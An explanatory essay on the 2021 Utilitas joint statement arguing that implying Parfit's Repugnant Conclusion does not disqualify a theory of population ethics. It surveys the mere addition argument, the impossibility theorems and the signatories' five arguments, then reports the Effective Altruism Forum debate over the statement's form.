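# The 2021 Joint Statement on the Repugnant Conclusion and the Reactions to It

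## What is the Repugnant Conclusion, and what did the 2021 statement say about it?

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy and welfare economics that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Its questions include whether a larger population can make up for a lower quality of life, and whether it is good in itself that more people live good lives. The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the field its present shape in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, where he derived a result that he could not accept and named it the Repugnant Conclusion. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), a group of 29 philosophers, economists and others, published a joint statement in the journal *Utilitas* titled *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They declared that nobody should rule out a theory of population ethics merely because it implies this result.

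### Parfit's claim

The Repugnant Conclusion is a claim about trading quality of life for numbers. Take any population of ten billion or more people whose lives all go extremely well. According to the conclusion, we can imagine a far bigger population that would be better, other things being equal, although everyone in it has a life barely worth living.

"Better" here compares outcomes, not anyone's conduct. "Other things being equal" sets aside other features, such as injustice, that might make the larger population worse. Welfare means how well a life goes for the person living it. A life with welfare above zero is worth living, and one below zero is not. Parfit (1986) pointed out in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* that a life can have welfare just above zero in more than one way. Its ecstasies might barely make up for its agonies, or it might be painless but drab. He asked readers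 to picture the drab kind, in which nobody suffers but people have only "muzak and potatoes".

The most direct argument for the conclusion starts from the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total welfare. Suppose that ten billion people each have welfare of 100, for a total of 1 trillion. A population with welfare of 0.1 each matches that total at 10 trillion people and exceeds it with one more. More generally, if *n* people have welfare *u*, then *m* people at a tiny positive level *e* have more total welfare whenever *m* is greater than *nu*/*e*, and the total view sets no limit on *m*. Parfit compared this to milk, the greatest quantity of which might be in a vast heap of bottles that each hold one drop.

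Parfit granted that nobody could ever face such a choice, because the world's resources are limited, but he did not think this answered the objection to the total view. He drew an analogy with the view that only the relief of suffering matters, which implies that painlessly destroying all life would be best. He argued that our inability to do this would not be a defence of that view. Some of the 2021 signatories give practical cases more weight than Parfit did.

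### Reaching the conclusion without the total view

Rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit's mere addition argument, which compares three populations, leads towards it from premises that many opponents of the total view accept.

| Population | Who exists | Sum of welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 billion | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 100 and 10 billion at 50 | 1,500 billion | 75 |
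| B | 20 billion at 80 | 1,600 billion | 80 |

The first comparison is between A and A+. Parfit imagined the two groups in A+ living on opposite sides of the Atlantic before anyone had crossed it, so that neither group wrongs the other. The extra people have lives well worth living, and their existence is bad for no one. It makes sense to ask whether it would have been better if they had never lived, because we would readily say yes if they were innocent people being tortured. But most of us cannot honestly say yes about people at level 50, so A+ seems no worse than A.

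A+ and B both contain 20 billion people, so ordinary moral principles apply. In the move from A+ to B, the better-off group loses 20 each, 200 billion in all, and the worse-off group gains 30 each, 300 billion in all. B has higher total and average welfare, and no inequality. Anyone who denies that B is better must hold that losses to the best-off matter more than larger gains to an equally large group of worse-off people. Parfit called this the Elitist View and expected few people to defend it.

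If B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A, then B is not worse than A. Concluding that B is better than A requires the further assumption that any two populations can be ranked against each other, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) makes explicit. With that assumption, A+ is at least as good as A, so B is better than A. A philosopher who thinks that some populations are not comparable can accept that B is not worse than A without accepting that it is better. The argument does not assume that a larger sum of welfare always makes an outcome better when the number of people changes.

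The next round starts from B. Adding 20 billion people at 40 and then levelling everyone to 64 gives 40 billion people, with higher total welfare, higher average welfare and more equality than the unequal population before it. If every round keeps these proportions, the population doubles each time and welfare falls by a fifth. After 31 rounds, about 21 billion billion people have welfare just under 0.1. Given transitivity (if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third), this population is better than A.

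The conclusion can also be reached in one big step instead of 31 small ones, by adding enough people at 0.05 to the original ten billion and then leveling everyone to 0.1. Parfit resisted this shortcut. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000) reports correspondence in which he rejected mere addition when the extra people have lives only just worth living. The gradual version is harder to resist at its start, because the first people added have lives well worth living.

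Parfit also had a second argument, which he thought harder to answer. It compares a smaller population with a larger one in which the same people are all better off, at level 105, and very many other groups live at level 45. Anyone who denies that the larger population is better must say that it would have been no worse if the extra people had never existed and everyone else had been worse off. A series of transfers follows. In each transfer, a best-off group loses a little and an equally large worse-off group gains much more. Repeating the additions and transfers eventually leads to a population whose lives are barely worth living.

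Parfit saw some promise in only one reply, a kind of perfectionism. On this view, as the quality of life falls, the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, at some point disappear, and perhaps no quantity of lesser goods can make up for their loss. He admitted that this view sometimes seemed crazy to him, partly because there is no sharp break between the best goods and the next best.

Because of these arguments, the Repugnant Conclusion is not only a problem for utilitarians. *The Repugnant Conclusion* (Arrhenius and Andersson 2022) describes it as a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters, at least when other things are equal.

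### Theory X and the impossibility theorems

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than which; economists call the resulting ranking a social ordering. In 1984 Parfit challenged his successors to find what he called Theory X, an axiology, or more broadly a theory of beneficence, that would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, block the mere addition argument and have no other unacceptable results. Theory X also had to solve the non-identity problem, which arises because a choice made now can change who is born later, so a child with a poor start in life may have had no chance of a better one. Parfit did not find Theory X, but he continued to hope that someone would.

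Theories of population ethics thus had to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion to be taken seriously. Ryberg (2019), in *Repugnant Conclusion*, still described the field's main task as answering its questions without having to accept that conclusion. Philosophers and economists designed theories to avoid it, but those theories had other problems.

- **The average view** ranks outcomes by welfare per person, so A easily beats a vast population at 0.1. But suppose that one person exists and lives in constant torture. On the average view it would be better if millions of people existed instead, each in torment only slightly less severe.
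- **Variable-value views** let each added life contribute less as the population grows, which puts a ceiling on what numbers can achieve. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed one such view. Arrhenius tested it on a single person with welfare of 100, using a setting in which each further person adds nine-tenths as much weight as the one before. Adding two people at +1 gives a value of about 92. Adding one person at −1 gives about 94, so the miserable life is the better addition.
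- **Critical-level views** count a life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds a set level above zero. In the version that Arrhenius discusses, lives below that level count against an outcome. With the level at 10, a hundred extra people at 5 subtract 500, while one extra person at −50 subtracts only 60. The life of suffering again comes out as the better addition.

The Sadistic Conclusion is Arrhenius's name for this last kind of result, in which it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare.

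The failure to find Theory X may have been bad luck, or the theory may be impossible. An impossibility theorem is a proof that no axiology can satisfy every condition on a list of individually plausible conditions. *What Should We Do About Future Generations?* (Ng 1989) shows that two such conditions together imply the Repugnant Conclusion. The first is that adding people with lives worth living, without affecting anyone else, never makes an outcome worse. The second is that a population with equal welfare is better than an unequal one of the same size with less total welfare. Ng concluded that Theory X does not exist.

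Many philosophers were willing to drop the condition on adding people, so Arrhenius proved a theorem that does without it. He showed that no axiology can do all of the following:

- prefer one population to another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than anyone in the other;
- treat the addition of more people at still lower welfare as at least as bad, wherever it is already bad to add some people who are worse off than those who exist;
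- allow some number of very good lives, added along with one life slightly below zero, to be at least as good an addition as the same number of people all barely above zero;
- avoid the Repugnant Conclusion;
- avoid the Sadistic Conclusion;
- avoid ranking an unequal population above an equal one of the same size with higher average welfare.

A theorem of this kind shows that the conditions on the list cannot all hold, but not which one to give up. A reader who is surest of the other five conditions can use it to prove that the Repugnant Conclusion is true, while a reader who is surest that the conclusion is false can use it to prove that at least one of the other five is wrong. Ng found the Repugnant Conclusion compelling and recommended the total view for impartial comparisons, whereas Arrhenius thought the arguments for accepting the conclusion were less than satisfactory.

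He has also pointed out other ways to respond to such a proof. One is to become a sceptic about morality, on the grounds that our firmest convictions contradict each other. Another is to explain away the proof's significance. For example, his 2000 theorem assumes that every pair of populations can be ranked. He conceded that the theorem fails without that assumption, but doubted that dropping it offered a satisfactory way out.

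Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion does not end the difficulty either. In *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) replaced the requirement to avoid the conclusion with a logically weaker and more convincing requirement, and still derived a contradiction.

### What the signatories agreed on

*Utilitas* published the statement online on 13 April 2021. It appears in volume 33, number 4, on pages 379 to 383. Zuber and colleagues begin by arguing that the Repugnant Conclusion was useful in the field's pioneering stage but "now receives too much focus", and that avoiding it should no longer be the central goal of research.

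Three numbered agreements follow.

1. The fact that an axiology or social ordering implies the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to show that it is inadequate. Put the other way round, a theory can be a minimally adequate candidate without avoiding the conclusion.
2. Many plausible principles imply the Repugnant Conclusion, but this is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent. The signatories leave open that there may be other reasons for moral scepticism.
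3. Other properties of a theory matter too, deserve weight, and may settle the choice between theories.

The second agreement is aimed at the sceptical response to the impossibility theorems. The third is the least contentious, because even a philosopher who insists on avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion needs further criteria. The average view and critical-level views both avoid it but differ in many other ways.

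Zuber and colleagues then list four things that they do not claim:

- They neither endorse nor oppose the Repugnant Conclusion, total utilitarianism or any other specific approach.
- They take no side on population policy, and make no claim about what population growth does to sustainability or anything else.
- They take no position on whether it is desirable for a theory to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. They say only that it is not necessary.
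- They neither assert nor deny that the conclusion, or the idea of a life worth living on which it depends, is well defined.

### A veto and a weight

The first agreement depends mostly on the difference between "necessary" and "desirable". If a job advertisement lists a degree as necessary, the employer rejects every application without one, whatever else it contains. If the degree is desirable, lacking one counts against an applicant, possibly a great deal, but other strengths may make up for it. Zuber and colleagues say that a theory of population ethics need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion to be adequate, but they do not say whether avoiding it is desirable.

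Suppose that one theory implies the Repugnant Conclusion and another avoids it but implies the Sadistic Conclusion. A researcher who thinks any acceptable theory must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion will reject the first theory without comparing the two. Under the first agreement, the researcher has to compare them, but may still choose the second theory after judging the Repugnant Conclusion to be the worse implication.

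There are at least four attitudes that a philosopher might take to the conclusion, and the first agreement conflicts with one of them.

| Attitude to the Repugnant Conclusion | What it means for a theory that implies the conclusion | Compatible with agreement 1? |
|---|---|---|
| It is true | The theory is right on this point, and theories that deny the conclusion are wrong | Yes |
| It is no objection | The implication does not count against the theory, perhaps because the conclusion has no clear meaning | Yes |
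| It is a defeasible objection | The implication counts against the theory, perhaps heavily, but other merits can outweigh it | Yes |
| It is a decisive objection | The theory fails, whatever its other merits | No |

Ng, who signed the statement, had held since 1989 that the conclusion is compelling. Parfit's 1986 argument is an example of treating the conclusion as a decisive objection. He wrote that most of us believe the vast drab population would be much worse than A, and that to keep this belief "we must reject the Total Principle".

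Signing the 2021 statement did not require accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, though people often wrongly describe the statement as 29 academics accepting it. A philosopher could agree with all three of the statement's points while still finding the conclusion deeply implausible and considering it the worst feature of the total view.

If the Repugnant Conclusion is false, any theory that implies it is also false. Someone certain that the conclusion is false must therefore reject every such theory, including the total view. Someone who thinks the conclusion is probably false should think the total view is probably false too, but strong arguments for the total view could still change both judgements. The first agreement concerns whether a theory is a "minimally adequate candidate", which means that it should stay under consideration, a lower standard than being true.

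The signatories give five separate arguments for this shared position. Each signatory endorses at least one of the arguments, and some reject one or more of the others.

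## What reasons do the authors give, and how strong are they?

The five arguments are not all compatible. The second treats the Repugnant Conclusion as a claim that may well be true, while the fourth suggests that it may have no definite meaning. Refuting one argument therefore answers only the signatories who rely on it. Each argument needs to show only that a theory can imply the conclusion and still deserve consideration, not that the conclusion is true.

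### Is the intuition reliable?

The case against the conclusion rests on an intuition: when people picture the two populations, the smaller and happier one seems better. Zuber and colleagues list several reasons to distrust this reaction. Many of them come from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who accepts the conclusion outright. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, describes four biases:

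- People may ask themselves which population they would rather live in. The answer favours the happier one however many people the other contains, so it cannot settle whether numbers matter.
- Beyond a certain size, all large numbers feel much the same. The promise of a billion years of some pleasure would excite most of us hardly more than the promise of a million. Our feelings about a population therefore follow its average welfare and barely register its size.
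- People are bad at compounding small quantities. If someone could fold a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times, most people would expect a stack of less than a hundred feet. It would be about 18 million miles thick.
- It is hard to tell how good an imagined life is. We could easily mistake a life at −1 for a life at 2, and the Repugnant Conclusion concerns only lives above zero.

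Torbjörn Tännsjö, one of the signatories, takes the last point further in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020). He suggests that ordinary lives in well-ordered countries may be only just above zero. He also changes the example so that the small population is ten billion blue whales, each contented for eighty years and enjoying 1,000 units of happiness. The large one is billions and billions of people who sleep for a third of their lives, are anxious or grieving for another third, and have one unit each. If the whales no longer seem clearly better, then the repugnance came from the muzak and potatoes rather than from trading quality for numbers. Parfit partly accepted this, writing that if the large population kept all the best things in life, thinly spread, the belief that it was better would be "less repugnant", though still hard to accept.

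The difficulty of grasping large numbers cannot be the whole explanation. A population of 20,000 people at welfare level 1 has twice the total welfare of 100 people at level 100, and it would fit in a sports arena. If someone still thinks the smaller population is better, difficulty imagining billions of people can't be the reason. Gustafsson (2022), in *Our intuitive grasp of the repugnant conclusion*, attributes the problem to extreme trade-offs rather than large numbers as such, which gives him an answer to small cases like this one.

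In a 2021 online discussion, *Why do you find the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant?*, a participant writing as MichaelStJules objected to sacrificing one person's welfare so that another could be born, even when the second person would be far better off. The last three biases do not explain this objection, because the case involves only two people, no tiny quantities and no life near zero.

Huemer instead explains reactions like this one as a bias towards people who actually exist. He imagines a couple who have two children and could have a third. The child would have a good life, but the parents would be slightly worse off. A friend advises that it would be better not to. They have the child anyway and name her Sally. Twenty years later, the friend says at a family dinner that it would have been better if Sally had never been born. The first remark sounds reasonable and the second does not,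 though both rest on the same facts. A defender of the intuition can reply that the second remark sounds bad because Sally is there to hear it. The example casts doubt on the intuition but does not show that it is mistaken.

Discrediting the intuition that the small population is better does not show that the large one is better, so anyone who wants to accept the Repugnant Conclusion needs a further argument. Tännsjö accepts that people who lose this intuition will not gain the opposite one.

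### Do the impossibility theorems support the conclusion?

The second argument is that the impossibility theorems can be read as proofs of the Repugnant Conclusion. Huemer offers a simple proof of this kind that uses three populations.

| Population | Who exists | Sum of welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same 1 million at 101, and 99 million others at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
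| Z | The same 100 million as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

Everyone who would exist in either A or A+ has reason to be glad of A+, because the original people each gain one unit of welfare and the added people have lives worth living. Huemer concludes that A+ is better than A. Z is better than A+ because it has higher total welfare, higher average welfare and no inequality. By transitivity, Z is better than A, and the same construction works for lives whose welfare is closer to zero.

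Parfit's mere addition argument showed only that A+ was not worse than A, and it also needed the assumption that any two populations can be ranked. In Huemer's version the original people gain, so he can say directly that A+ is better.

Opponents who find the conclusion unacceptable can still reject one of the proof's premises. The average view, critical-level views and most variable-value views reject the first step. The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels question transitivity. Opponents could also reject the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that whether one outcome is better than another does not depend on what else is available. Without it, someone can say that A+ beats A and Z beats A+ when only the two outcomes being compared are available, but that A is best when all three are. The pairwise comparisons then do not combine to show that Z is better than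 A. The drawback is that adding an option can reverse the ranking of two others, as when a diner who chose fish over chicken switches to chicken on hearing that there is also steak.

The theorems give the statement only weaker support, because they leave open which condition to give up. Every theory violates at least one condition on the list, so if violating any condition were enough to reject a theory, we would have to reject them all. A philosopher who treats avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion as a requirement, but the other conditions as negotiable, needs a reason that the theorems do not supply.

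### Do the rival theories really avoid it?

Dean Spears and Mark Budolfson, an economist and a philosopher who both signed the statement, argue that no such reason is available, because the theories that supposedly avoid the conclusion imply cases just like it. In *Repugnant conclusions* (2021), they point out that the usual definitions compare two complete populations, but real choices always leave some people unaffected, at least those who have already died. They therefore widen the definition to include choices about which people to add to an unaffected population.

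Suppose that 1 trillion people exist at welfare 0 whatever we do, and that we can add one of two groups.

| Group added | Resulting sum | Resulting population | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion at 100 | 1 trillion | 1.01 trillion | 0.990 |
| 200 trillion at 1 | 200 trillion | 201 trillion | 0.995 |

On the average view, it is better to add the 200 trillion people with lives barely worth living. The same can be true when the unaffected people also have lives worth living. If there are 100 trillion of them with welfare of 0.5, adding the ten billion excellent lives gives an average of 0.51, while adding 100 trillion people at 1 gives 0.75.

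The average view sometimes favours the repugnant-looking option when the total view does not. In one of Spears and Budolfson's examples, ten unaffected people have a wellbeing of −10, and we can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at a millionth of a unit. Adding the ten raises the average to −0.5, while adding the 10,000 raises it to about −0.01, so the average view favours the 10,000. The total view favours the ten because they add 90 units of wellbeing rather than 0.01.

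Their theorem generalises this and strengthens it. It concerns the Very Repugnant Conclusion, that a population of very good lives can be worse than one with many terrible lives plus enough lives barely worth living. On the total view, for example, ten billion people at 100 are worse than ten billion at −100 together with slightly more than 2 trillion at 1. Spears and Budolfson prove that a theory implies this conclusion, for some choice of unaffected population, if it ranks all populations consistently, ignores who is who, and meets two further conditions:

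- As the rest of the population grows, a small group's effect on the overall evaluation shrinks towards nothing.
- Either a larger population is better than a smaller one when everyone in both has a life worth living, welfare is equal within each, and the larger one's level is higher; or any equal population above zero is better than any equal population below it.

The proof starts with an unaffected population that is slightly worse off than the people with lives barely worth living. If that population is large enough, adding the excellent lives hardly changes the overall level. Adding enough lives barely worth living raises it more, nearly to the level of those lives, even if some terrible lives are added too.

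The theorem covers the total view, the average view and variable-value views, along with versions that give extra weight to the worse off. It does not cover views with a critical level above zero, or the view that only the worst-off person's welfare counts. *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (Budolfson and Spears 2022) describes the result as also covering critical-level views, but a note in the same chapter excludes those with a critical level above zero.

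Spears and Budolfson's second result covers the theories that escape the first. These theories imply that it can be better to create many terrible lives than many wonderful ones, as long as enough other people each receive a tiny benefit. This result broadens the idea of a repugnant conclusion considerably, since the benefits can go to people who exist anyway.

One reply is that the average view still avoids the case Parfit described. Spears and Budolfson answer that if it is repugnant to choose drab lives over excellent ones, it remains so when there are bystanders in a distant place or time. Arrhenius, who had a comparable result, instead thinks that the wider requirement excludes too many theories at once and that we should drop it as a test (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears 2021, *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*).

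Which lesson is right depends on what people find repugnant. Someone who objects to replacing excellent lives with drab ones has no obvious reason to drop the objection when there are also bystanders whom the choice doesn't affect. But someone who objects to a whole world of drab lives can point out that, in the example above, almost all lives are drab whichever option is chosen. The example also requires unusual bystanders, because a larger group of barely good lives wins on the average view only if the bystanders are worse off, on average, than that group. People who have already died could be those bystanders only if their lives were, on average, worse than barely worth living.

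The case against variable-value views may hold without such bystanders. In *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, Spears and Stefánsson (2021) make what they consider plausible assumptions about the size and welfare of the world's population over time. They find that, under these assumptions, variable-value views have implications that should seem repugnant to anyone who rejects the total view because of the Repugnant Conclusion.

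Another reply appeals to minimalist views, which count only the reduction of bad things such as suffering or frustrated desires. On these views nothing positive can offset a terrible life, so they avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Some of them imply that creating many terrible lives could be better if it slightly reduced the suffering of enough other people. Their defenders find this less repugnant because the benefit is relief from suffering rather than extra pleasure for people who were already content. This is a fair reply to the claim that every plausible theory is in the same position, but minimalist views face the old objection that painlessly ending all life would be best if only the relief of suffering matters.

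### Does the conclusion matter in practice?

The third argument is that theories implying the Repugnant Conclusion may recommend nothing repugnant among the options anyone will ever have. The best-developed example is climate policy, where the total and average views may both recommend cutting emissions as fast as is politically possible, even though they value changes in population very differently. Budolfson and Spears cite calculations of the best carbon tax under each view. Both taxes were more ambitious than current policy and probably more ambitious than politics would allow, so the practical advice was the same.

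Arrhenius and colleagues give another example, investing in the education and status of young women in developing countries. They suppose that this would raise average welfare and reduce births this century, while limiting climate damage enough to increase the number of good lives later. If so, both views support it. They mention non-human animals as a likely exception, because natural selection and other ecological forces may hold the average welfare of a wild species roughly constant while its numbers change. The two views could then have very different implications.

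They also prove that a theory can match the total view for every population up to some enormous limit and still avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by ranking larger populations differently. A policymaker could use such a theory without deciding how to rank populations past the limit. This makes it acceptable to use the total view's rankings for policy, but it isn't a defense of the total view itself, which applies to populations of any size.

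A limit on population size may not remove the repugnance either. Arrhenius and colleagues consider a limit of 10^58 lives, based on an estimate of how many simulated human lives the energy in the universe could support. If a very good life is worth 100 barely good ones, then for any population of fewer than 10^56 very good lives, some possible population of barely good lives is still better on the total view. Parfit's original population of 10^10 is far below that threshold.

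None of this answers Parfit's point that a theory can fail because of an imaginary case, even one that nobody could bring about. The third argument is more effective against the assumption that imaginary cases are the best evidence. Zuber and colleagues suggest that, when we adjust principles and judgements to fit each other, judgements about cases we might really face may deserve more weight. On that approach, an implausible result about 10 trillion people still counts against a theory, but less than an implausible result about a carbon tax would.

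### What is a life worth living?

The fourth argument draws on the work of John Broome, a philosopher and economist who signed the statement. The Repugnant Conclusion refers to lives barely worth living, so it needs a zero point on the scale of welfare. If nothing fixes that point before we rank populations, we cannot use the conclusion to test rankings.

Suppose we call a life worth living when adding it makes the world better. A supporter of the total view might then put the dividing line at 0 on some scale of personal welfare, and a supporter of a critical-level view might put it at 10. Both could accept a sentence about "lives barely worth living", but the first would mean lives at 0.1 and the second would mean lives at 10.1, which may be quite pleasant. Spears and Budolfson report that Broome sets zero at the critical level, whether or not a life at that level is neutral for the person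 living it. He accepts the resulting version of the Repugnant Conclusion as unintuitive but tolerable.

The obvious response is to define zero differently. Huemer sets it at the state in which it makes no difference to a person whether they go on living or cease to exist. Economists often set it at a life that is as good for the person as a life without any experiences. If either definition works, the Repugnant Conclusion has a clear meaning and the fourth argument fails.

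If neither works, the total view has a problem too. On that view, twenty people at welfare level 7 are better than ten people at level 12, because the sums are 140 and 120. If the zero point moves up by five, the same lives count as 2 and 7, the sums become 40 and 70, and the smaller group is better. The average view gives the same ranking both times. An argument that there is no independent zero therefore removes a famous objection to the total view, but it also removes what the total view needs to compare populations of different sizes.

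### What about person-affecting views?

The fifth argument, for which Zuber and colleagues cite the philosopher Melinda Roberts, is that some person-affecting views also fail to rule out the larger population. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Such views are usually rivals of the total view, and people often adopt them because they deny that there is any reason to create happy people for their own sake.

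A person-affecting view may give us no reason to prefer the small population if the two populations have no members in common and a life barely worth living is the best life possible for each person in the large one. If we bring about the large population, the people in it have no complaint, because otherwise they would never have existed. The people in the small population never exist, so they have no complaint either.

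*The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* develops a view on which the result depends on whether the populations overlap. If the members of the small population would also exist in the large one, but worse off, only the small population is permissible. The paper therefore claims only that the view avoids "some versions" of the Repugnant Conclusion.

This argument also supports a weaker claim than the one Parfit described. Zuber and colleagues say that the large population may be "at least as good (or as permissible)", whereas the Repugnant Conclusion is that it would be better. To reach "better", a person-affecting view would need some reason in favour of the large population, and the argument shows only that there is no reason against it. The weaker claim is still enough to trouble anyone who holds such a view and finds it repugnant even to call the two populations equally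 good.

Person-affecting views also face objections. Huemer considers a change that slightly benefits everyone now alive and creates ten billion people who live in constant agony. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, and existing cannot be worse for someone than never existing, then this change is an improvement. Whether or not person-affecting views are right, accepting the fifth argument gives a philosopher no further reason to accept the total view.

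### Parfit's later position

The statement ends with a remark from a 2017 article by Parfit. He had earlier rejected a principle because it led to the Repugnant Conclusion, but he now called this a mistake, writing that it is unjustified to dismiss strong arguments "merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible". Zuber and colleagues add that he might never have agreed with their three claims.

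Parfit had not come to accept the conclusion. In a 2016 article, *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, he tried to escape it by arguing that comparisons between populations are often imprecise. Two careers may be so different that neither is better, and a small pay rise in one may not change that. If populations are like this, each population in the mere addition argument can be not worse than the one before, while the last is still much worse than the first, because "not worse than", unlike "better than", is not transitive.

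Huemer designed his version of the proof partly to block this reply, by making everyone in the original population better off at the first step. But Parfit's approach suggests that if imprecision can remain after a small pay rise, it may also remain after a gain of one unit each, in which case A+ would not be better than A. That answer requires denying that an outcome is better when everyone who would exist in either outcome has reason to prefer it.

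## What did critics object to, and how were they answered?

Three days after the statement came out, Rutgers University's Center for Population-Level Bioethics, where Budolfson worked, announced that it was the most downloaded paper in *Utilitas*. The centre's news item, *Mark Budolfson leads 29-author statement on the Repugnant Conclusion* (2021), also quoted a tweet by Simon Beard of Cambridge University calling the statement "an epoch-defining paper". The centre was publicising its own researcher's work, and downloads show that people were interested in the paper but not whether they agreed with it.

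In a companion essay, *The repugnant conclusion is a puzzle that has occupied philosophers and economists* (2021), Spears, the statement's corresponding author, suggested that it may be "time to move on". Spears (2021) also announced the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. The comments under his post are the fullest recorded debate about the statement. Most of the criticism there concerned its form. One commenter agreed with every claim in the statement but still found its publication "odd and inappropriate".

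### Argument or authority?

Another commenter thought the statement contained little argument and so amounted to an opinion with impressive names attached. It seemed to the commenter to put social pressure on anyone who still found the conclusion repugnant. The commenter added that everyone already knows philosophers hold a variety of views, so there would be no point in a paper in which some utilitarians announced that the usual objections to utilitarianism fail.

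One reply was that population ethics is a special case. Many moral philosophers revere Parfit, most later work continued his search for Theory X, and the name "Repugnant Conclusion" suggests that the conclusion is unacceptable. Nothing similar is true of utilitarianism, because nobody founded normative ethics to defeat it.

Other commenters replied that some of the arguments for tolerating the conclusion are decades old, so a journal would probably reject a paper that only repeated them. If a field has overlooked good reasons, someone has to restate them, and a joint statement in a leading journal reaches more researchers than a blog post. The critic warmed to the paper after reading these replies, but still doubted that philosophers should ask their peers to defer to them.

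The signatures show that a fair number of specialists reject the veto, but not that any particular argument is sound, because the signatories do not all rely on the same one. Readers also cannot settle whether the arguments are sound from the statement alone, since it gives each one about a paragraph and leaves the details to the works it cites.

### Is it a petition?

The commenter who agreed with every claim compared the statement to a petition. The philosopher Agnes Callard had argued in the *New York Times* in 2019 that philosophers should not sign petitions. She objected to the politicisation of philosophy itself, not to philosophers taking part in politics. When philosophers discuss the ethics of their own profession, she wrote, "we should do so philosophically and not by petitioning one another". The commenter granted that the statement is not exactly a petition, but doubted that a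 journal would have accepted it without so many distinguished names.

Spears replied that population ethics has always included economists, who are more likely than philosophers to write in groups and for policymakers. He cited the Lancet Commissions as a valuable example of joint statements about method. In his home field, sanitation in developing countries, researchers had made a similar statement because they feared that others were misunderstanding a few prominent randomised experiments.

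He also denied that the *Utilitas* paper merely asks people to pay less attention to a topic. He said its main claim is agreement 1, which takes a substantive position on what makes a theory adequate. In reply, the critic quoted the passages where Zuber and colleagues say that the conclusion receives too much focus, but conceded that "basically" had overstated how much the paper was about attention.

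Callard's argument is more troubling for the statement's claim that the Repugnant Conclusion gets too much attention than for agreement 1. Philosophers can dispute agreement 1 in the ordinary way, by arguing that the Repugnant Conclusion is bad enough to justify rejecting a theory on its own. It is much harder to argue about how much attention is too much. The comparison with medicine is also imperfect, because philosophers can check the arguments about the Repugnant Conclusion directly, while readers of a medical panel's report may have to trust its members' judgement of data they cannot assess themselves.

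Another commenter defended even the claim about attention, arguing that people reason better if they sometimes ask whether they are spending too long on one problem, and that the same should be true of a field. The critic accepted this and explained that the worry was about what would happen if many-author papers became a common way for a field to ask that question.

### What if such statements became common?

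One critic objected that the statement's list of signatures was not a survey, unlike the IGM Experts Panel, which polls economists and publishes the spread of their answers. Nobody had polled population ethicists, so the critic argued that 30 equally prominent people might have been willing to say that the Repugnant Conclusion is very important. The critic asked whether they should publish a paper too.

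One commenter suggested that the statement was useful in the way a survey is, because it showed that several leading moral philosophers accept the conclusion. This reply fails because people could sign without accepting the conclusion, and the statement gives no information about those who did not sign. A rival list of 30 names would not refute agreement 1, but it would remove most of the reason to defer to the statement's list.

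The critic also imagined ways the practice could go wrong, but stressed that these were an outsider's speculations, not accusations. A moderately well-known academic might sign a draft without much thought in order to appear alongside people such as Ng, Toby Ord and Hilary Greaves. A prominent academic might collect signatures for the claim that their own subfield deserves more attention, then use the paper to raise money. A junior researcher might have an important idea that depends on the Repugnant Conclusion, hear from colleagues that experts now think the topic gets too much attention, and decide not to publish.

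Spears answered that all academic publishing has incentives of this kind. Some people exaggerate their disagreements or invent new ideas to start a career, and others defend old views to keep one. Because time and attention are scarce, experts have to decide somehow what to concentrate on. This answer makes the risks seem less exceptional but does not remove them. The older expectation carried a similar risk for junior researchers. If a theory must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion to be taken seriously, a young philosopher with a promising theory that implies it also has a reason not to publish.

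### What should replace the old aim?

A more sympathetic commenter agreed that the field had gone stale and was mostly "footnotes to Parfit", but thought that the statement offered no way out. In the commenter's view, analytic philosophy tends to produce many increasingly refined solutions to a problem whose framing nobody questions. The standard example is the attempt to define knowledge. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases in which someone has a justified true belief that does not seem to be knowledge, and philosophers have been proposing and refuting improved definitions ever since.

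The commenter argued that the philosophers who disrupted such industries also showed what better work would look like. W. V. O. Quine criticized attempts to reduce the meaning of each sentence to possible experiences, but he also proposed that sentences have meaning only as parts of a whole web of beliefs, which gave others something to develop. Zuber and colleagues end by saying that experts may one day agree on the correct approach, which may or may not imply the Repugnant Conclusion. The commenter suggested that Quine would have had little influence if he had said only that experts might one day agree about meaning.

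Another participant responded by citing the statement's conclusion, where Zuber and colleagues point out that many public decisions affect the world's future population and that population ethics is essential for making them properly. This implies a programme of work on problems that bear on such decisions. A critic replied that unless the statement gives a new reason to care less about the Repugnant Conclusion, it gives none to care more about anything else.

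That last reply is too demanding, because an old reason can still be a good one. But the statement does not explain how researchers should work on practical decisions while the value of extra people is still disputed among theories. Some of its signatories had begun such work elsewhere, for example by comparing what the total and average views imply for climate policy. That work illustrates the alternative better than the statement's closing paragraph does.

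### Does giving up intuitions undermine ethics?

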